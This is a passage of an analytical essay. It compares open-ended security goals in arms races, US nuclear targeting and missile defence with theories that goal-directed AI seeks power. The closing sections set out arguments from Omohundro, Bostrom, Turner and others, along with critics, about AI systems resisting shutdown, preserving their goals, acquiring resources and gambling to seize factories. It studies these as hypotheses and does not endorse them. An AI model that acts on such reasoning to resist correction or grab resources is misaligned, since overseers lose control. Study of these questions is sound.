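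The limit comes entirely from a and b, the terms for cost. If either is zero, their product ab is also zero, and even weak positive reactions produce a runaway race. A single state that ignores cost can therefore draw a thrifty rival into an endless race, provided that each reacts to the other. A state that has a grievance and ignores cost keeps arming even if its neighbour never responds. In the example, its spending would rise by at least $10 billion every year. The planner in the previous section likewise had no reason to stop, even though nobody was racing against her, and rivals only make her requirement grow faster.

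Goodwill can reverse a runaway race if it comes early enough. Suppose the grievances in the runaway case become −10 on both sides. Two states that each spend $50 billion will now disarm, each cutting its spending by $5 billion a year at first and by more later. If they each spend $150 billion, they will keep arming, because at that level their fear of each other outweighs the goodwill.

Richardson said his equations describe what people would do if they did not stop to think. The states in the model never negotiate or look ahead. In reality, a race ends in war, bankruptcy or an agreement long before spending becomes infinite. He fitted the model to the military budgets of the two European alliances from 1909 to 1913, a series too short to test it well. Jervis thinks the theory suits this period because governments then believed the offensive had the advantage and reacted sharply to each other's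 budgets. Where defence has the advantage, a state can restore its security by adding less than its rival added, so k and l are small in Richardson's model and each response is smaller than the one before.

### How much power a security-seeking state should want

John Mearsheimer, the leading offensive realist, argues in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that even a state that wants only to be safe should take good opportunities to gain power at its rivals' expense when the likely losses are acceptable, even if arming might provoke them. He reasons that no authority stands above states to protect them, every great power has some ability to attack, and no government can be sure what another wants now or will want in ten years. A state also cannot calculate how big a lead over its rivals would be enough. He concludes that a state is safest when it is so strong that no other state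 can threaten it.

Mearsheimer comes close to saying that the demand for security has no limit, but he expects states to stop somewhere. He argues that armies cannot easily cross oceans against a defended shore, so a state can realistically hope at most to dominate its own region and keep rivals from dominating others. He also expects states to wait when the losses from expanding would be too great. Both limits come from what the state is able to do, and its objective would still favour going further.

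Defensive realists think that the pursuit of safety itself gives a state a reason to stop gathering power. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states care first about keeping their position, and that other states tend to combine against any state that becomes too strong. Charles Glaser added in *Realists as Optimists* (1994) that a state can't be sure whether a rival is greedy or frightened. A frightened rival becomes more dangerous when its neighbour arms and less dangerous when its neighbour shows restraint.

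Wolfers had described the difficulty similarly, placing nations between two extremes. Some are committed to attacking whenever an attack promises success, and only strength will stop them. At the other extreme are nations that no opportunity would tempt, and frightening them with a build-up does more harm than anything else. Statesmen can never be certain which kind they face.

With six boats guarding the port, the chance of a serious attack is about 0.16 per cent. A seventh would halve that chance if the neighbour across the strait is a committed enemy. But if the neighbour is merely nervous, and the seventh boat makes it three times as likely to attempt an attack, the risk rises by half, to about 0.23 per cent, even though the boat stops half of the attempts that would have got through. If the officer thinks the two kinds of neighbour are equally likely, the boat makes no difference to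 her expected risk. If she thinks the nervous kind is more likely, the boat raises the expected risk, and she should refuse it even if it is free.

That gives a planner who cares only about security a reason to stop buying boats, which diminishing returns could not give her. But her order still requires her to pursue better locks, an inspection agreement or a direct telephone line to the neighbour's admiral if any of these would lower the risk even slightly.

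Mearsheimer answers that the officer cannot rely on her estimate of the neighbour, because a nervous government may give way to a greedy one after the next election or coup. Jervis accepts that leaders cannot bind their successors, but replies that states are hard to destroy and that one able to survive a surprise attack can wait for clearer signs of danger. Which of them is right depends on how quickly intentions change compared with the time a state needs to rearm, and on how strongly rivals respond to arms in the meantime.

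Mearsheimer would see evidence for his theory if great powers regularly took easy opportunities to expand and benefited from doing so. He cites a tally in which the side that started the war won 39 of 63 wars between 1815 and 1980. Defensive realists would look at what happened to the winners afterwards. Napoleon, imperial Germany and imperial Japan all won wars and then provoked coalitions that defeated them, which suggests that a state can win most of its wars and still become less safe.

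Much of the evidence fits both theories. Historians have long argued about whether Germany went to war in 1914 to become a world power or to save a weakening ally. Jervis considers the question partly misleading, because German leaders believed so firmly in the offensive that either motive would have led them to attack. After 1871, Bismarck's Germany was the strongest state on the continent and stopped expanding, as a defensive realist would expect of a state that was safe enough, but Mearsheimer attributes the restraint to fear that further conquest would unite the other powers against it. The theories are easier to tell apart when a strong state's neighbour suddenly becomes weak and nobody else can intervene. Mearsheimer's theory predicts that the strong state will take what it can, while a defensive realist expects a state that already feels secure to leave its neighbour alone.

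## Two cases in numbers: nuclear targeting and missile defence

The United States had 2,280 nuclear weapons in 1955, 12,305 in 1959 and more than 23,000 in 1961, according to a paper by the historian David Alan Rosenberg in the Naval Historical Center's *More Bang for the Buck* (1994). Cheaper bombs and fear of the Soviet Union explain part of this growth. The arsenal also grew because planners kept finding more targets and wanted to be very sure of destroying each one.

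### More targets

In the late 1940s, US planners aimed their few bombs mainly at Soviet cities and industry. A 1948 plan assigned 133 bombs to 70 cities. The next year the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, added refineries, power stations and other sites whose loss would slow a Soviet invasion of western Europe. In August 1950 they added the Soviet Union's means of delivering atomic bombs and gave these targets first priority.

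The number of large Soviet cities changed slowly, but the number of bomber bases could rise every year. By 1955 the planners had identified about 960 airfields. Motherboard's *The US Declassifies Its 1959 List of Cold War Nuke Targets* describes a study of weapons needs for 1959 by the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the air force's nuclear bombers. The study listed 1,100 airfields and 1,200 population centres. As reconnaissance improved, planners found more targets, which required more weapons and then more aircraft to carry them. Officers in the other services called this "bootstrapping". But SAC had a serious reason to want every airfield on the list, since bombers from any airfield it missed might destroy an American city.

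In 1957 army and navy planners jointly argued that SAC was assigning more weapons to each installation than necessary. They proposed a shorter target list for use if a Soviet attack left only a quarter of the American strike force. Both services stood to gain from a shorter list, since the government could spend the savings on forces for smaller wars. But around the same time, army leaders were contemplating a total requirement of 151,000 nuclear weapons for their own service, most of them for the battlefield.

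### More weapons for each target

In December 1960 the US government approved the first Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP-62), which combined the services' nuclear forces in one attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's briefing for President Kennedy, *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the planners began with more than 80,000 potential targets and cut them to 3,729 installations. Since one weapon could often destroy several neighbouring installations, they needed only 1,060 aim points. They assigned weapons to each aim point until the chance of delivering at least one was as high as they wanted.

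Suppose that one weapon has a 0.7 probability of destroying its target, and that each weapon succeeds or fails independently of the others. The probability that n weapons all fail is then 0.3^n, and the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.3^n

Two weapons give 0.91, three give 0.973 and four give 0.992. The table applies this to 1,060 aim points.

| Required chance of destroying each target | Weapons per target | Total weapons | Targets expected to survive |
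|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 1,060 | 318 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 2,120 | 95 |
| 0.97 | 3 | 3,180 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 4,240 | 9 |

The Pentagon's research director, Herbert York, described the same pattern to the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, in February 1961. He said that lowering the required probability of severe damage from 90 to 70 per cent would halve the force, and raising it to 99 per cent would double it. Burr (2004) recounts this exchange in *The Creation of SIOP-62* and gives the plan's totals. Alert forces would deliver 1,706 weapons to 725 aim points. With enough warning, the full force would deliver 3,240 weapons to 1,060 aim points, or about three per aim point.

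Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the navy, complained in November 1960 that the plan required 97 per cent assurance for 202 aim points. The planners later kept that standard for only seven, but required 95 per cent for another 215. The plan also averaged an 85 per cent chance of delivery, above the Joint Chiefs' minimum of 75 per cent, as Burr (2007) reports in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*.

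Two bombers at the same base can fail together, so SAC's planners assigned different kinds of aircraft and missiles, based in different places, to important targets.

A required probability of 0.97 is a bounded goal for a single target, since the planner stops after three weapons. The total can still grow if someone lengthens the list, raises the required probability, or sets a standard for the list as a whole. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 1,060 targets, a planner would need eight weapons on each, or 8,480 altogether. A planner who thinks of each surviving target as a lost American city could easily ask for that many.

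The definition of success also raised the number of weapons required. The planners counted damage from blast and ignored fire and radiation. They assumed that a weapon that missed did no damage, although Burke pointed out that "misses will kill a lot of Russians and Chinese". When McNamara asked how many weapons the plan would assign to a city like Nagasaki, the answer was three, each with a yield of 80 kilotons. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki had a yield of 22 kilotons.

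General Nathan Twining, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had defended a large force in 1959, arguing that winning a general war was so important that "any error in judgment should be on the safe side". That principle justifies the port officer's spare boat or two, but it doesn't specify how large the error may be.

In practice, production set the limit. The army's chief of staff, General George Decker, complained that SIOP-62 simply reflected what the available forces could do. According to Kennedy's briefing, the planners had indeed given a target to every weapon system due to enter service during the life of the plan. Targets therefore justified weapons, but new weapons also led planners to add targets.

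President Eisenhower wanted a limit and could have imposed one from outside. In 1958 he said there was a human limit to the devastation people could endure, and he asked which targets would paralyse the Soviet Union most economically. Yet in February 1960 he approved the broad mix of military and urban targets that became the basis for SIOP-62. That November, two months before Eisenhower left office, his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, reported on the nearly finished plan, and Eisenhower told his naval aide that it frightened the devil out of him.

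Rosenberg suggests two reasons why Eisenhower had not acted earlier. Eisenhower believed that the more terrible a nuclear war looked, the less likely the Soviet Union would be to start one. Limits on American weapons would also have helped the Democrats in Congress, who were accusing him of letting the Soviet Union get ahead in bombers and then in missiles.

### Assured destruction

McNamara set a threshold for the nuclear force. It would be sufficient to deter a Soviet attack if enough of its weapons could survive one to inflict unacceptable damage in return. He called this capability "assured destruction". By the late 1960s, his department defined it as the ability to kill 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy 50 per cent of Soviet industry.

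Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who had worked on these questions in McNamara's Pentagon, published the supporting calculations in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, an official summary, says that McNamara gave Congress the same figures. The figures are based on an assumed Soviet population of 247 million in 1972. An equivalent megaton measures explosive power, adjusted because one large bomb destroys less area than several small ones with the same total yield.

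| Equivalent megatons delivered | Soviet deaths | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 million | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 52 million | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 74 million | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 96 million | 39% | 77% |
| 1,200 | 109 million | 44% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 116 million | 47% | 77% |

The returns diminish because a country has a limited number of large cities. Feiveson, Ullman and von Hippel (1985) estimated that a single 100-kiloton warhead could destroy about 50 square kilometres, an area that holds around 100,000 people in a typical large city. An attacker who has destroyed the biggest cities must aim the next warhead at a smaller city.

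Doubling the attack from 400 to 800 equivalent megatons destroys only one more percentage point of industry but kills another 22 million people. Someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible would therefore still have a use for the larger force. McNamara could stop because he had specified how much damage was enough and because further weapons cost money.

His threshold falls between 200 and 400 equivalent megatons. According to Brookings' *How Much Was Enough*, he calculated in 1964 that 400 would suffice. The force has to be larger than the amount it must deliver, because some missiles will fail and a Soviet attack will destroy others. Burke thought that 232 warheads, which would fit on fewer than 15 Polaris submarines, could destroy the Soviet Union, but the navy needed a larger fleet to be sure that enough of them survived. If only half the weapons would get through, the country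 must buy twice as many, which is a large but finite allowance.

### What the threshold did and did not limit

Enthoven and Smith admitted that the threshold was a "judgment" that McNamara had reached and the president and Congress had accepted. In 1965 McNamara spoke of destroying a quarter to a third of the population and two thirds of industry, but by 1968 he was asking for less. The table shows what a given force would destroy, but not how much destruction would deter Soviet leaders. For that reason Payne (2012), a critic of the method, objects to its "apparent mathematical precision".

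He is right about the precision, but an arbitrary threshold can still be useful. If McNamara had chosen any figure between a fifth and a third of the population, his requirement under the table would have been between about 180 and 550 equivalent megatons. The full SIOP-62 strike would have released 7,847 megatons, according to the journalist Fred Kaplan, though the figure in equivalent megatons would be somewhat lower because many of the weapons were very large. Planners could disagree by a factor of three about what deterrence required and still agree that they had far more than enough.

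A more damaging objection is that the people who aimed the weapons did not use the threshold. SIOP-63, which took effect in August 1962 with McNamara's approval, gave the president more choices, including attacks that avoided cities, but it still required a 90 per cent expectancy of severe damage to nuclear sites. Its planners assigned about 80 weapons to greater Moscow. In June 1964, the year of McNamara's calculation, a review showed that the war plan's guidance required 95 per cent damage to the most important nuclear targets, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction* (2018).

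Assured destruction was mainly a rule for deciding how many weapons to buy. A long target list need not contradict a limit on purchases, since there is little reason to leave an existing missile without a target. But the longer list could still be used to argue for more missiles. Admiral Roy Johnson, a former deputy director of the targeting staff, said in 1980 that overkill had built up SAC's prestige and created the need for a larger budget. Johnson was a navy officer and hardly neutral, but Eisenhower had reached a similar view. According to Rosenberg, whom Burr quotes, the president realised that the plan might be "an engine generating escalating force requirements".

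Even when the threshold was used as a rule for buying, politics also affected how many weapons were bought. The air force wanted as many as 3,000 Minuteman missiles, and McNamara held the number to 1,000. David Halberstam, in *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), describes a meeting early in the administration at which White House aides argued that 450 would do the same job as the 950 McNamara was then requesting. By this account, McNamara agreed, but said that 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress without getting murdered.

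The limit on missiles also left the number of warheads free to grow. The total American stockpile, which included battlefield and air-defence weapons, peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967. That September McNamara said publicly that the country had more strategic warheads than it had planned or needed. From 1970 the air force and navy deployed missiles that could each strike several targets. The Minuteman III carried three warheads and the navy's Poseidon about ten. The number of warheads rose steeply while the number of missiles stayed the same, so the limit did little to reduce what the missiles could destroy.

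### Limiting damage at home

McNamara's staff also studied "damage limitation", which means reducing American losses if deterrence fails. A country can try to destroy enemy missiles before launch, shoot them down in flight or shelter its people. Damage limitation is a security objective in the strict sense, whereas assured destruction concerns how much harm the United States could inflict. The numbers also make damage limitation much harder to achieve.

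The Soviet figures in the table show why when read from the defender's point of view. Cutting an attack from 1,600 to 800 equivalent megatons saves 20 million people, cutting it from 200 to 100 saves 15 million, and stopping the last 100 saves 37 million. Per equivalent megaton, stopping the last 100 saves nearly fifteen times as many people as stopping the first 800. American cities differ from Soviet ones, but they also hold a large part of the population, so the American curve should have a similar shape.

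Because the attacker gains less from each additional warhead that gets through, the defender gains more from each additional one stopped. A planner who has stopped three quarters of the attack therefore has the most to gain from stopping the remaining quarter. At some point the next interceptor still costs more than it is worth, but the returns do not level off before then. Better defence stops adding benefit only when nothing gets through.

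The enemy can also move her back up the curve by adding warheads, an expensive example of the security dilemma. The Systems Analysis Office, where Enthoven and Smith worked, found that a nuclear exchange would kill very large numbers of Americans and Russians whether the United States defended no cities, 25 cities or about 52. In 1967 McNamara rejected a defence against a full Soviet attack because he expected Moscow to enlarge its forces in response, but he approved a limited defence against China, which then had very few weapons.

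### Golden Dome

For decades after that, American governments mostly tried to defend the country only against small attacks. The present system has 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, meant to stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. On 27 January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a much larger shield, now called Golden Dome, to defend Americans against "any foreign aerial attack", including one by Russia or China. It was also meant to protect the country's ability to retaliate, a far more limited task.

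That May, Trump said the shield would cost $175 billion, would be ready in about three years and would stop close to 100 per cent of incoming missiles. In July Congress provided about $25 billion, and in November the Space Force awarded the first contracts for prototype interceptors in orbit. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, put the cost at $185 billion in March 2026.

Independent estimates range much more widely because they assume different levels of protection. In May 2025, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) examined orbiting interceptors that could stop one or two North Korean missiles. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute compared several complete shields in *Build Your Own Golden Dome* (September 2025).

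| Estimate | Protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| CBO | Orbiting interceptors against one or two North Korean missiles | $161–542 billion over 20 years |
| Harrison, cheapest shield | Limited defence against tactical threats | $252 billion over 20 years |
| Harrison, most expensive shield | Robust defence against every type of aerial threat | $3.6 trillion over 20 years |
| Official, 2026 | The planned Golden Dome | $185 billion |

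Harrison's most expensive shield costs about fourteen times as much as his cheapest. New technology can lower the price of a given level of protection. The CBO's figures, for example, were at least a third lower than its earlier ones because rockets had become cheaper. But a planner can easily spend that saving on a more ambitious aim.

The formula for nuclear targeting also shows why the size of the attack matters so much in missile defence. Suppose each interceptor has a 0.7 chance of stopping a warhead, which is generous, since present long-range interceptors have hit their targets in only a little over half of their tests. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all ten warheads in an attack, the defender needs four interceptors for each, or 40. Against 100 warheads, the defender needs six for each, or 600, and against 1,550, eight for each, or 12,400. The largest attack is 155 times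 the size of the smallest but requires 310 times as many interceptors, because the defender must stop each warhead more reliably when there are more of them. Decoys would increase all three totals.

Interceptors in orbit are constantly circling the earth, so only a few are close enough to a launch site at any moment to catch a rising missile. In 2025 the American Physical Society estimated that stopping a quick salvo of ten solid-fuel missiles would take about 16,000 interceptors.

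Supporters of missile defence reply that a shield need not be perfect to be worth having. In 2023 the Strategic Posture Commission, a bipartisan group set up by Congress, recommended defences that could defeat "coercive" attacks by Russia or China. These are limited strikes, or threats of them, meant to frighten the United States out of helping an ally. If Moscow could fire three missiles at an American port and expect them all to arrive, it might hope to deter the United States from intervening without starting a general war. If a shield could stop ten missiles, Moscow would have to fire many more, and the attack would no longer look limited. An attacker also cannot know which missiles will get through, so any plan that depends on hitting particular targets becomes less reliable.

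The casualty table supports this argument when the attack is small, because every warhead stopped saves a great many people. It gives much less support to partial defence against a massive attack, since stopping even half of 1,600 equivalent megatons would still leave most of the deaths. A planner whose aim is to "defeat up to ten missiles" can also work out when she has enough interceptors, which she can't do if the aim is to defeat "any foreign aerial attack".

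Critics expect Russia and China to respond even to a partial shield, because neither can be sure that it will stay partial. In May 2025 the two governments jointly condemned the project as destabilising. In 1985, when President Reagan was planning an earlier shield, his adviser Paul Nitze proposed building a defence only if it could survive an attack and if adding to it cost less than the extra missiles needed to overcome it. If a defence fails that test, the enemy can cancel each improvement for less money, and the defender should stop building. The order of January 2025 does not require the new shield to pass such a test.

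### Two nuclear rivals

A similar disagreement now affects the size of the American nuclear force. The New START treaty, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. China was never a party to it. The Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 600 warheads in 2024 and would have more than 1,000 by 2030.

The Strategic Posture Commission argued in 2023 that the United States must prepare to deter Russia and China at once, since one might attack while American forces were busy with the other. It wanted changes to the nuclear force partly because the growth of China's arsenal had created more targets. Charles Glaser, James Acton and Steve Fetter disagreed in *Foreign Affairs* that year, arguing that the existing arsenal could already deter both countries and that the case for more weapons depended on a plan to destroy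 China's nuclear forces.

China has built at least 300 new missile silos. Covering 300 silos with two warheads each, as in the 0.9 row of the targeting table, would take 600 warheads, more than a third of the old treaty limit. China may not have put a missile in every silo, but American planners cannot safely ignore one that looks empty. China can therefore increase the American requirement by building silos, even if it leaves some empty. If the United States only needs to be able to retaliate against Chinese cities and industry, the silos do not add targets. It would still need some additional warheads for a second country, depending on how much damage it thought sufficient.

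Supporters of a larger force point out that since 2013 official American guidance has ruled out intentionally targeting civilians. Many of them also consider a threat to destroy cities immoral and hard to believe. They would rather threaten an enemy's leadership and armed forces, which they think its rulers value most. A planner could still set a threshold for that kind of threat, such as the ability to destroy half of China's missile force. But she would have to revise her requirement whenever China built more missiles, because there would be more targets to destroy.

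## How open-ended goals are said to make AI systems seek power

A port officer guards a port because her superiors ordered her to, but an AI system might protect itself without orders if it worked out that staying switched on, keeping its goal and gathering resources would help it achieve that goal. It would then seek security as a means to the goal, such as making paperclips, and how much it sought would depend on what the goal required.

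### Survival, a fixed goal and resources

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro used the example of a robot built to play chess. He argued that, unless its designers took great care, even this robot, if sufficiently capable, would resist being switched off, because it could not win games while off. He argued that it would also try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He called these tendencies "drives" and said advanced AI systems would have them "unless explicitly counteracted".

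Bostrom thought that "drive" wrongly suggests an urge, like hunger, that an agent might feel and resist. His version relies only on reasoning from ends to means. He first argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. If he is right, we can't assume that a very intelligent machine will have sensible goals, but we can still ask which means would be useful for achieving them.

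Survival is useful to any agent whose goal concerns the future, even one that doesn't value its own life, because an agent that still exists can act on its goal. Bostrom considers keeping the goal more basic than staying alive, since a program that can copy itself may not need any particular copy to survive as long as something with the same goal carries on. If an AI that makes paperclips lets its owners turn it into a stamp collector, it should expect fewer paperclips, which is a loss by its current goal. He allows for exceptions, such as an agent that might change its goal so that others would trust it to keep a bargain.

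Bostrom's argument about resources is the closest to the military one. He thinks a superintelligent AI that cared only about what happens on its home planet would still have reason to harvest the rest of the cosmos, partly to build ever stronger defences around the planet. This is like Wolfers's expanding perimeter, except that each new outpost would use almost none of the AI's resources, because a single self-reproducing probe could build them all. The AI might therefore keep expanding even if each addition did very little good, as the officer would if patrol boats were free.

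Bostrom does not expect every agent to behave like this. An agent that can't expand easily might do better to spend its resources on the goal itself, and one that arrives late might find that rivals have already taken everything. He also wrote that strategic dealings between powerful agents could change the argument in ways nobody yet fully understood.

### A choice between one end state and three

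*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) formalizes part of this argument. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in which the world is in one of a finite number of states. The agent's actions move it between states, and it collects a reward that depends on the state it is in. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward.

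Suppose an agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it reaches state A and stays there for good. If it goes right, it reaches a junction, where it chooses B, C or D and stays there for good. Each state has a daily reward, an independent random number between 0 and 1. The agent knows all the rewards before it sets off.

If the agent will collect rewards for a very long time, its total reward depends almost entirely on which of the four end states it reaches, not on its one day at the junction. Each end state is equally likely to be the best, so the best one lies to the right three times in four. If A is being switched off, three quarters of such agents will avoid it, even though A was no more likely to have a low reward than B, C or D.

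Counting gives the same result without any random draw. The rewards 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 can go to the four end states in 24 different ways. A gets the 0.9 in six of these, and in the other 18 the agent should go right. Turner and colleagues generalised this counting. Their main theorem is roughly that if the long-run outcomes in one direction include a copy of those in the other, then under at least half of the rearrangements, leaving out ties, an agent that maximises its average reward does best in the direction with more outcomes. They apply it to Pac-Man, where a player caught by a ghost enters a single "game over" state but a living player can reach thousands of different long-run outcomes. Staying alive is better under most ways of assigning rewards, including many that have nothing to do with the game's score.

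They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The power of a state s is

((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

where R(s) is the reward of the state itself, which the agent can no longer affect, and V*(s) is the most it can earn from s onwards. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, says how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. E means the average over all the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front turns a total into an average per step. In the example, state A has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number between 0 and 1. The junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three.

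More power in this sense isn't always worth having. Turner and colleagues give an example in which a longer route can reach three end states and a shorter one can reach only two of them. The longer route gives more power, but the shorter one is the better choice two times in three, because the longer route is worth taking only if the third end state is the best.

### What the theorem assumes

The first assumption is that the agent chooses optimally and can see the whole state of the world. Turner and colleagues point out that trained systems rarely choose optimally and that in many real tasks the agent can see only part of that state. They also say their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

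In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) relaxed the requirement that agents choose optimally. They examined a range of ways of making decisions and asked whether an agent is "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing its settings could redirect it to different outcomes. A satisficer can show the same tendency as a maximiser. If it lists every end state with a reward of at least 0.5 and picks one at random, it goes right three times in four whenever the list isn't empty. But if it checks A first and stops there when A is good enough, it goes left half the time. The tendency can therefore survive without maximising, though it then depends on how the agent searches.

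The second assumption is a long horizon. With a discount rate of γ, the agent should go right whenever

(1 − γ)·h + γ·m > a

where h is the reward at the junction, m the best of B, C and D, and a the reward at A. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of this is 1/2 + γ/4.

| Discount rate γ | Approximate horizon | Chance that going right is best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 step | 50% |
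| 0.5 | 2 steps | 62.5% |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 72.5% |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 74.8% |

An agent that cares only about the next step compares A with the junction and ignores the choices beyond the junction. Turner and colleagues also prove a result that holds at every discount rate γ, but it requires one side to contain a step-by-step copy of the other, and few environments meet that condition. Even then, the advantage of more options disappears at γ = 0 if all the rewards come from the same distribution.

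Whether a time horizon counts as long depends on how long it takes to gain power and use it. Discounting the future does not necessarily stop an agent from expanding. Bostrom notes that an agent planning to send out a probe in a hundred million years discounts the resources the probe will require along with the gain. A low enough discount factor (γ) does discourage expansion, because the agent uses resources on each probe before it benefits.

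The third assumption is symmetry among rewards. Every way of rearranging them counts equally, as if a designer were just as likely to reward a machine for staying in a corner as for doing a useful task. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards, but warn that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find.

### Whether the goal has to be unbounded

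The agent seeks power mainly because it maximises reward over a long horizon. The theorem does not support the common summary that unbounded goals make AI systems seek power, since no reward in the example exceeds 1 and the paper's definition of power assumes bounded rewards. A goal can lack a limit on amount, duration or certainty, and the theorem depends on the lack of a limit on duration, because the agent goes on collecting rewards indefinitely.

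In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Turner similarly said that maximising an objective seemed an "unnatural or improper frame" for producing the properties people want from a very powerful AI. He based this view partly on the theorem.

Leaving a goal unlimited in amount mainly affects how much an agent will risk for power. Suppose an AI system runs one paperclip factory and could try to seize a thousand. If it fails, its owners switch it off and it makes nothing. The table compares three goals, using invented figures. The value of the first is the number of paperclips made, in units of one factory's output. The value of each of the other two is the chance of reaching a target, beyond which more paperclips add no value.

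| Goal | Value with one factory | Value with a thousand | Chance of success needed to make the attempt worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| A target that one factory can almost certainly meet | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 99% |
| A target that would take 500 factories | 0.001 | 0.9999 | 0.1% |

The first system will take a desperate gamble because a thousand factories are worth a thousand times as much to it as one. The second has a capped goal and already has almost everything it wants, so it has a great deal to lose by gambling. The third also has a capped goal, but it gambles as readily as the first because it has almost no chance of reaching the cap with what it already has. A cap therefore makes a system cautious only if the system can probably reach it without seizing anything.

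If the seizure carried no risk, all three systems would attempt it. The second would gain less than one percentage point, but it would lose nothing by trying, and it could use the extra factories to check its work. The cap limits how much risk the system would accept to gain power, but doesn't remove its reason to take power when there is no risk.

When rewards are bounded, extra options also add little once an agent has many. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the best of three averages 0.75 and the best of a thousand averages about 0.999, so further options can raise the average by only about 0.001. An agent with a thousand options may prefer ten thousand, but it would give up very little to get them. Bostrom argues that a first superintelligence would value improving its own mind very highly, but he specifies that its goals are "fairly unbounded".

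### What random desires make likely

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random, and asks what an imagined superintelligence he calls Sia would then do. Sia is as likely to be pleased by one possible world as by another, and knowing how much she likes some worlds doesn't help us predict how much she likes the rest.

Gallow proves that when Sia faces a single decision between two acts, with no later choices, Sia is equally likely to prefer either act, whatever the acts are. The three-in-four result is consistent with this because the agent in that example makes a second choice at the junction. If chance picked B, C or D instead, the agent would compare A with the average of three random numbers, and its probability of going right would fall to one half. Having more outcomes on one side raises the probability of going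 that way only if the agent can choose among them.

Gallow finds that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to preserve her desires, and to choose acts that allow more choices later. In his simplest example of preserving desires, Sia can either keep her present desires and choose between two prizes, or change her desires in a way that will make her take the first prize. Keeping them gives her the better of two possible worlds, while changing them gives her a third. If her liking for each world is drawn from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three.

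He does not find the same support for survival or resources. A bias towards acts that allow more choices later can even work against survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Most of her possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so, other things being equal, she is more likely to play. Even when Sia is more likely to do one thing than others, she may still be unlikely to do it. Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

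This is a good reason to distrust predictions that a superintelligence with random desires would almost certainly try to exterminate humanity. It's a weaker reason for comfort, because Gallow's results depend on which decision Sia faces, and he doesn't estimate how often real decisions would resemble the roulette game or a choice where one option leads to a single end state.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, another philosopher, Nathaniel Sharadin, objects to an earlier step in the argument. Bostrom's thesis requires an account of what makes a means promote a goal. Sharadin considers philosophers' main accounts, including the view that an act promotes a goal by making the goal more likely to be achieved, and argues that none supports the alarming conclusion.

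The probability view has a problem if it ignores the agent's own choices. Any event that makes the harbour more likely to be full of ships makes it less likely not to be full, so for every goal that an event promotes, there is an opposite goal that it hinders. But an agent that controls the harbour can either fill it or empty it, so control helps with both goals. The thesis is therefore more plausible for abilities that an agent can use in different ways than for particular events.

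### Which options give more power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses this idea to defend the claim that AI agents tend to seek power. He defines gaining power as becoming able to bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. On this definition, if one position offers everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first offers more in every direction, as extra money or energy might, practically every agent will choose it and accept at least a small risk to reach it.

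Survival roughly fits this definition because a surviving agent can usually do nothing, which has the same result as being destroyed. Free information also fits because an agent can ignore it. Real choices are usually harder to rank because each closes off options the others leave open.

Tarsney proves that this difficulty is unavoidable. In one of his examples, an agent chooses between two abilities, here with ten possible outcomes. The first is to rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second is to make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The table shows the chance of a good outcome for two kinds of agent.

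| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are good, one is bad | 100% | 92% |
| Hard to please: one outcome is good, nine are bad | 11% | 25% |

Neither ability gives more power in every sense, so the agent's choice between them depends on its goals. A planner with a security objective is easy to please in Tarsney's sense, because she is content with most futures and wants power over the few in which the port burns. A system designed to make as many paperclips as possible is hard to please, because only a few extreme futures come near its ideal. Tarsney's utilities all lie between 0 and 1, so his proofs, like Turner's theorem, don't require an unbounded goal.

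He concludes that the claim about power contains some truth but may be little help in predicting how agents behave in a world like the present one, where even the strongest cannot control everything and trying is dangerous. The claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of an agent with a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better for any goal, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Even then, an agent might decline it if its other prospects were already very good or the downsides of trying were very large, as the second system in the factory example does. Similarly, Mearsheimer's states stop expanding when they run into oceans and rivals.

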